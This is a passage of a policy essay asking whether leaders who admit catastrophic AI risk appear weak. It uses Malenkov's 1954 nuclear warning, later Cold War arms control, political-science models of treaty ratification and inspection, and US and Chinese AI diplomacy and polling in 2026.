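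Not everyone in China read the request this way. The columnist Chen Xia, whom Asia Times also quoted, called it a tactical move before the midterm elections. State media also had an obvious reason to tell Chinese readers that the Americans were scared. Beijing took part in the September talks anyway, so appearing scared seems to have done Washington little harm beyond some loss of prestige.

American officials describe their position differently. Less than two weeks before he received Xi in Washington, Trump said that the United States was ahead. In November, Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in the same interview in which he insisted that American laboratories keep their lead. This implies that a country that is ahead can talk without weakening its position. Both governments therefore treat willingness to talk as evidence of who is winning, and each interprets it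 in its own favour.

The United States could warn of the danger and offer to ease some chip controls in return for a slowdown. Such an offer would be hard to mistake for fear of losing, because a government worried about its lead would not willingly give part of it away. A desperate government would more likely tighten the controls, as Washington did in November, though Chinese officials might still call the offer desperate.

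### How Malenkov's rivals used his warning against him

The Soviet Union provides the clearest case of a leader getting into trouble for admitting a catastrophic risk. On 12 March 1954, less than two weeks after the United States tested its most powerful hydrogen bomb, Premier Georgy Malenkov said in an election speech that a new world war would mean "the destruction of world civilisation". Time's *The Cold War* reported that this was news to Russians, whose leaders, including Malenkov, had told them for years that another war would destroy only capitalism.

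Malenkov's warning had consequences for the budget. A CIA study compared what Soviet leaders said about nuclear war that winter and spring. Malenkov appeared to think that nuclear weapons had made war unusable for either side, and he said little about the need for more defence spending. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and Marshal Kliment Voroshilov held that a third world war would still mean only the death of capitalism. They and Nikita Khrushchev, the party secretary, wanted to spend more on defence. The analysts had to infer these positions from small differences between speeches.

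Malenkov soon dropped the warning. He told one chamber of the Supreme Soviet, the national legislature, that there could be "no doubt that the aggressor would be crushed", according to Time. Khrushchev told the other chamber that a war would end in the collapse of the capitalist system.

Despite Malenkov's retreat, the party's Central Committee met on 31 January 1955 to remove him as premier. Part of the transcript survives in the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955). Molotov called the remark about civilisation "a very dangerous theoretical error". He said communists existed to overthrow capitalism and could not do so while telling themselves that the final struggle might kill everyone. Khrushchev complained that foreign communists had taken the remark for official policy. He also said he had feared in 1953, when Churchill was eager for a summit,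 that Malenkov would "get frightened and surrender" if he met Churchill face to face.

The formal charge was that the warning helped the enemy. In a decree that Khrushchev read out on 8 February, the Central Committee called the warning "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful", according to Wilson Center's *[Uncorrected] Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955). The committee argued that people who expected the end of civilisation would stop resisting those who threatened them with atomic bombs. Khrushchev added that such a phrase could only "demobilize" people. Opponents of AI warnings now make a similar argument. Vance's complaint about hand-wringing and the Chinese fear of falling behind are both based on the assumption that people who dwell on a danger will stop working to win.

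Malenkov's rivals used his truthful warning about nuclear war against him, but they already wanted him gone for other reasons. The decree also blamed him for poor administration, bad harvests, favouring consumer goods over heavy industry, and his long alliance with Lavrenti Beria, the executed secret police chief. His colleagues spent much of the meeting on his willingness to give up East Germany. In an April 1955 report, reproduced in NATO's *Communist Statements on Atomic Warfare* (1955), NATO officials traced the power struggle mainly to a dispute over collective farms. Malenkov protested that the others had looked at his speech beforehand. If they had, they objected only once it was useful to do so.

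The Soviet bloc had been using the same warning abroad. In a survey in that document, the French delegation to NATO pointed out that communist-backed peace campaigns had spent years warning of humanity's annihilation to get atomic weapons banned. After Malenkov's fall, the French communist leader Maurice Thorez had to tell a party newspaper that it had exaggerated. The bloc had used talk of catastrophe to put pressure on Western governments, but treated it as a mistake once a Soviet premier applied it to Soviet policy. Chinese leaders face a milder form of this problem. They risk little by calling for human control of AI in speeches in Washington or Shanghai, but would risk more by saying that China's own laboratories should slow down.

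The French diplomats thought the Soviet line became tougher when Moscow was weak or had suffered a defeat, because it needed to keep up its followers' morale. So a government that denies a danger in order to look strong may not convince its rival.

### The same warning from a stronger position

A year after Malenkov's removal, Khrushchev told a party congress that war was not inevitable, and Malenkov, still a member of the leadership, warmly supported him. *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy* (Gallagher and Southard, 1960), a study by two CIA analysts, follows what Khrushchev said about war from spring 1957 to January 1960. He admitted early on that the Soviet Union would suffer great losses. From autumn 1959 he usually said the results of a war would be terrible "for mankind" and predicted hundreds of millions of victims. He even spoke of the destruction of everything history had created, which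 is almost what he had condemned Malenkov for saying.

By then he had much less to fear. The Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellites in 1957, and Khrushchev dominated the leadership. He also combined his warnings with boasts. In January 1960 he said that the Soviet Union would survive a nuclear war and that the West "would suffer incomparably more". In the same speech he claimed a lead in missiles and proposed cutting the armed forces. Gallagher and Southard warned that he chose his words for political effect, so they are better evidence of what he could safely say than of what he believed.

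He gained the missiles and defeated his rivals at about the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. The case suggests that leaders can admit a danger more easily when they feel secure at home and can claim to be strong abroad.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev acknowledged the danger of nuclear war together, so neither could accuse the other of losing his nerve. At their summit in Geneva in November 1985, they jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already said this in his own speeches, after several years of heavy military spending had made it hard for Americans to call him soft. Two years after the summit, the two men signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles and let each side send inspectors to the other's territory.

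Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the 1985 sentence in Shenzhen in November 2026. An equivalent sentence about AI might be that nobody can win a race to build systems that people cannot control. The analogy fails in several ways.

- **Evidence.** By 1954 the world had seen Hiroshima and the hydrogen bomb tests. Nobody has seen AI cause a catastrophe, so a leader who warns of one is relying on forecasts that other experts dispute.
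- **What causes the danger.** This difference matters most. Reagan and Gorbachev promised not to start a war that neither wanted, and both could go on building weapons the next day. A leader who says that AI may escape control is saying that the development itself is dangerous, including his own country's.
- **The value of the product.** A warhead earns no money in peacetime, while both governments count on AI for growth.
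- **The balance.** The two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces in 1985. The United States leads in AI, so the same words would ask more of Washington if they led to a limit.

### Why hawks find it cheaper to make a deal

A leader with a tough reputation, like Reagan, may be able to admit a danger more safely than one without. Political scientists have studied this possibility since Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, went to China in 1972. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains the advantage with a formal model and then compares four American arms control treaties.

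In their model, a president negotiates a treaty that the Senate must approve. The president knows whether the other country is likely to keep its word, but the senator with the deciding vote doesn't. Each politician values the resources left for civilian use and the country's share of the two sides' combined military effort. More hawkish politicians put more weight on the military share. Formally, the value is (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*), where *m* is the share of resources the country spends on its military, *r* is the rival's share and *g* measures hawkishness.

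Suppose, for illustration, that each country spends 20% of its resources on its military and a treaty would cut both to 10%. With *g* at 0.8 for a hawk and 0.45 for a dove, the formula gives these values:

| President | No treaty | Both countries cut | Rival cheats and only one's own country cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.200 | 1.300 | 1.167 |
| Dove | 1.025 | 1.125 | 1.050 |

Hawkish and dovish presidents both like a treaty that the rival keeps. But a dove would prefer a treaty to no treaty even if the rival cheats, because the dove wanted to spend less on weapons anyway, while a hawk would not. Senators can therefore infer from a hawk's signature, but not from a dove's, that the rival will probably comply.

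A dove can get around this by winning over a respected, well-informed hawkish senator, usually by promising something in return, which Kreps and colleagues call the *ratification premium*. The senator's support can persuade others even if they know about the bargain, because a real hawk would not endorse a dangerous treaty in return for a small concession.

The historical comparison fits the model. Nixon and George W. Bush had no trouble getting their treaties approved. Jimmy Carter came close to winning approval for his by offering more defence spending, but a series of crises with the Soviet Union then made the necessary concessions too large. Barack Obama got New START through the Senate in 2010 after agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. The comparison illustrates the model but is a weak test of it, because four treaties are a small sample and the presidents faced different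 Soviet and Russian leaders.

If the theory is right, Trump could reach an AI agreement with China with fewer concessions at home than a Democrat could. Few Americans would suspect a president who talks constantly about winning of wanting to slow down for its own sake. A Democratic president would probably have to offer China hawks something, most obviously tighter chip controls. That would be a worse bargain than Obama's, because Russia could accept American modernisation outside the treaty, but chip controls are the restrictions China most wants removed. Tightening them to win approval in Washington could make China reject the agreement.

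But a hawk also has to want a deal. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) argues that hawks have more credibility at home, doves have more motivation to make a deal, and which matters more depends on whether leaders face elections. Democratic leaders need the credibility because voters can punish them for being too soft. Voters can't do that in an autocracy, so a dove there is free to pursue peace, and foreign governments like dealing with a leader who is eager for it.

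Goldfien tested this on the rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s and between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s. The two differ in most other respects, but in both an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove. Reagan and Menachem Begin needed their tough reputations to win support for the deals at home, while Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat were free to make bold offers. Both cases succeeded, so we can't tell from them how often the same pairing fails.

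On this account, Trump and Xi are each only half suited to an agreement about AI. Trump has the credibility but has shown little desire to slow anything down. Xi has no voters to convince, but he has told the Politburo to "win superiority" and is not obviously a dove. Goldfien also expects a hawkish reputation to be of little use with an autocrat's colleagues, because they know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. Malenkov's fall shows that an unelected leader can still lose power for looking soft if his colleagues are strong enough to remove him. Xi's colleagues are much weaker than Malenkov's were, so he could probably admit the risk more frankly than he has without endangering his position.

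### Why leaders resist inspection and early limits

Admitting risk may lead to demands for inspection, and inspection can expose real weaknesses. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem and applies the model to arms talks in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

In the model, one country can arm in secret and the other tries to find out. A deal lasts only if the first country expects to lose more by being caught than it could gain by cheating. Suppose a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding in any one period, which would reveal it to everyone, and spies have a 20% chance of spotting a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. The chance of the cheating being discovered in that period is then 28%. If inspectors raise the chance of spotting an unfinished programme to 80%, the overall chance of discovery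 rises to 82%. But the inspectors may also learn where the country is vulnerable and make an attack on it more tempting. If no level of inspection reveals enough for one side while being safe enough for the other, the two can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, which the head of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting British promises to defend it. The great powers did agree on limits for large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards and which spies could easily count.

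Outsiders can badly misread a government's refusal to allow inspections, as they did in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein blocked inspectors in the 1990s because they might help the United States overthrow him, not because he was hiding weapons. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security. Senior American officials took his resistance as proof that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the war in 2003.

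During the INF Treaty negotiations, Washington first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides solved the problem by agreeing to much narrower access. At the one missile factory that inspectors monitored, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

AI combines the problems of these cases. Large data centres are as easy to see as battleships, but what happens inside them is secret. Chinese officials might not want Americans to count China's best chips, since a low number would show how well the export controls work and a high one would reveal smuggling. American companies would worry that inspections could expose their model weights. A government might therefore admit the danger and still refuse to let anyone check what it was doing about it.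 People in both capitals would probably take such a refusal as proof of bad faith.

Governments may also prefer to wait. Perry World House, citing Justin Key Canfil's article "The Opacity Trap: Why States Wait to Govern Emerging Technologies" (2026), says that states want to stay flexible when they first adopt a technology. A government that doesn't know what AI will be able to do in three years can't easily tell what it would give up by accepting a limit now.

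Canfil's related working paper, *Controlling Tomorrow*, examines when states accept limits on a technology before it matures. He finds that such limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect their early lead to be short. He draws on two little-known cases, weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea, and on original data on such agreements since 1850.

If Canfil is right, the Global Times had reason to be suspicious, because a request for early limits would be evidence that the country making it expects to be overtaken. But Washington should then be interested in limits too, since America's best public models are only about three months ahead of China's. Trump's confidence that America is winning may therefore be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than any fear of looking weak.

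### Do voters punish governments that admit the risk?

American leaders who worry about seeming weak on AI may be misjudging the public. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults. Given a choice, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Large majorities of both parties' supporters chose the rules.

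In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey specifically about superhuman AI. In the survey, 64% of American adults said that such systems should never be built, or not until they were proven safe and controllable, while 5% wanted them as fast as possible. The institute has an interest in the result, but its findings are consistent with Gallup's.

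Neither result shows that voters would accept falling behind China. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, so some people may have been thinking about their personal information. Most people who say they would accept slower progress have never had to decide what they would give up for it. Public concern about catastrophe has probably grown since these surveys. ABC News reported in September 2026 that it was already rising before the Washington summit.

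People can also hold an opinion without voting on it. Shortly before the Senate approved New START, a Pew survey that Kreps and colleagues cite found majority support for the treaty, although 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. An agreement on AI incidents or chip inspections might attract as little attention. If so, a president who signed one would lose no support from most voters and gain little.

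The midterms of November 2026 were the first national elections after a series of strong warnings about AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they focused mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well.

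These election results are decent evidence that American politicians can support AI safety without being punished for it. They are weaker evidence that voters reward such support, because many causes backed by a party's allies do well when the party wins by wide margins. Hardly any candidates ran on slowing AI development regardless of what China did, so the elections did not test the most politically damaging admission.

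In a 2024 Ipsos poll cited in Stanford University's AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the party promotes. Above all, someone can like AI products and still want strict rules for dangerous models. The poll suggests that Xi is under little public pressure to slow down, but it doesn't show how people would react if he did.

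### Prestige, lobbying and disbelief

The idea that governments admit the risk when doing so wins them prestige without requiring them to give anything up fits China well. Its leaders often warn about AI at international events, but Beijing has not required its companies to test for loss of control. American observers have mostly not taken Xi's warnings as a sign of fear, and Roytburg thought they helped China look responsible. This reaction counts against the general claim that admitting the risk looks weak, since China is behind the US and has more reason to hide its anxiety. But Xi's listeners could also assume that he was asking the Americans to be careful.

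Trump's record is much harder to explain this way. He could have called for human control of AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 without giving anything up. Instead he told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Roytburg reported. That same week, Bessent was working more quietly on an incident channel. The contrast would fit a belief that admitting the risk looks weak, but it would also fit a president who dislikes international organisations and a Treasury secretary with a practical problem to solve.

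Domestic politics explains more of the American record than rivalry with China does. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI within hours of taking office, a change that came from the election rather than from any Chinese advance. Objections from David Sacks and others later helped to shorten the review of frontier models. In China, Singer and Sheehan found swings between growth and control, which partly followed leaders' view of the economy.

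AI companies do not always get their way, partly because they disagree with each other. Sam Altman told the Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. If AI companies decided the government's position, these statements would probably have softened it. But Roytburg reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not share the other executives' view. The White House could therefore side with part of the industry whichever position it took.

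Kreps, who co-wrote the study of arms control treaties, gave ABC News a simpler explanation for the lack of action. She said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have "professed the value of AI for global competition". A leader who has told the public for years that AI will decide the future cannot easily explain why the country should build it more slowly. On this view, the obstacle is a leader's earlier promises to win, which could make it hard to slow down even if nobody thought caution was weak.

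It is also possible that Trump means what he says and thinks the fear of AI destroying humanity is a hoax. That would explain why his administration has prepared much more seriously for hackers and foreign spies than for models that escape control. The incident channel and the task force's request for a report on "model control" suggest that some of his officials are less sure. Disbelief is a weaker explanation in China, where the Safety Governance Framework describes loss of control in detail, though Xi himself may not be worried about it.

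Leaders who don't believe in the risk and leaders who fear looking weak may both stay silent in public, so the best way to tell them apart is to look at what they say in private. Historians can do this for Malenkov because transcripts of his colleagues' attacks on him became public decades later. Researchers studying Trump and Xi have only speeches, readouts and the occasional leak.
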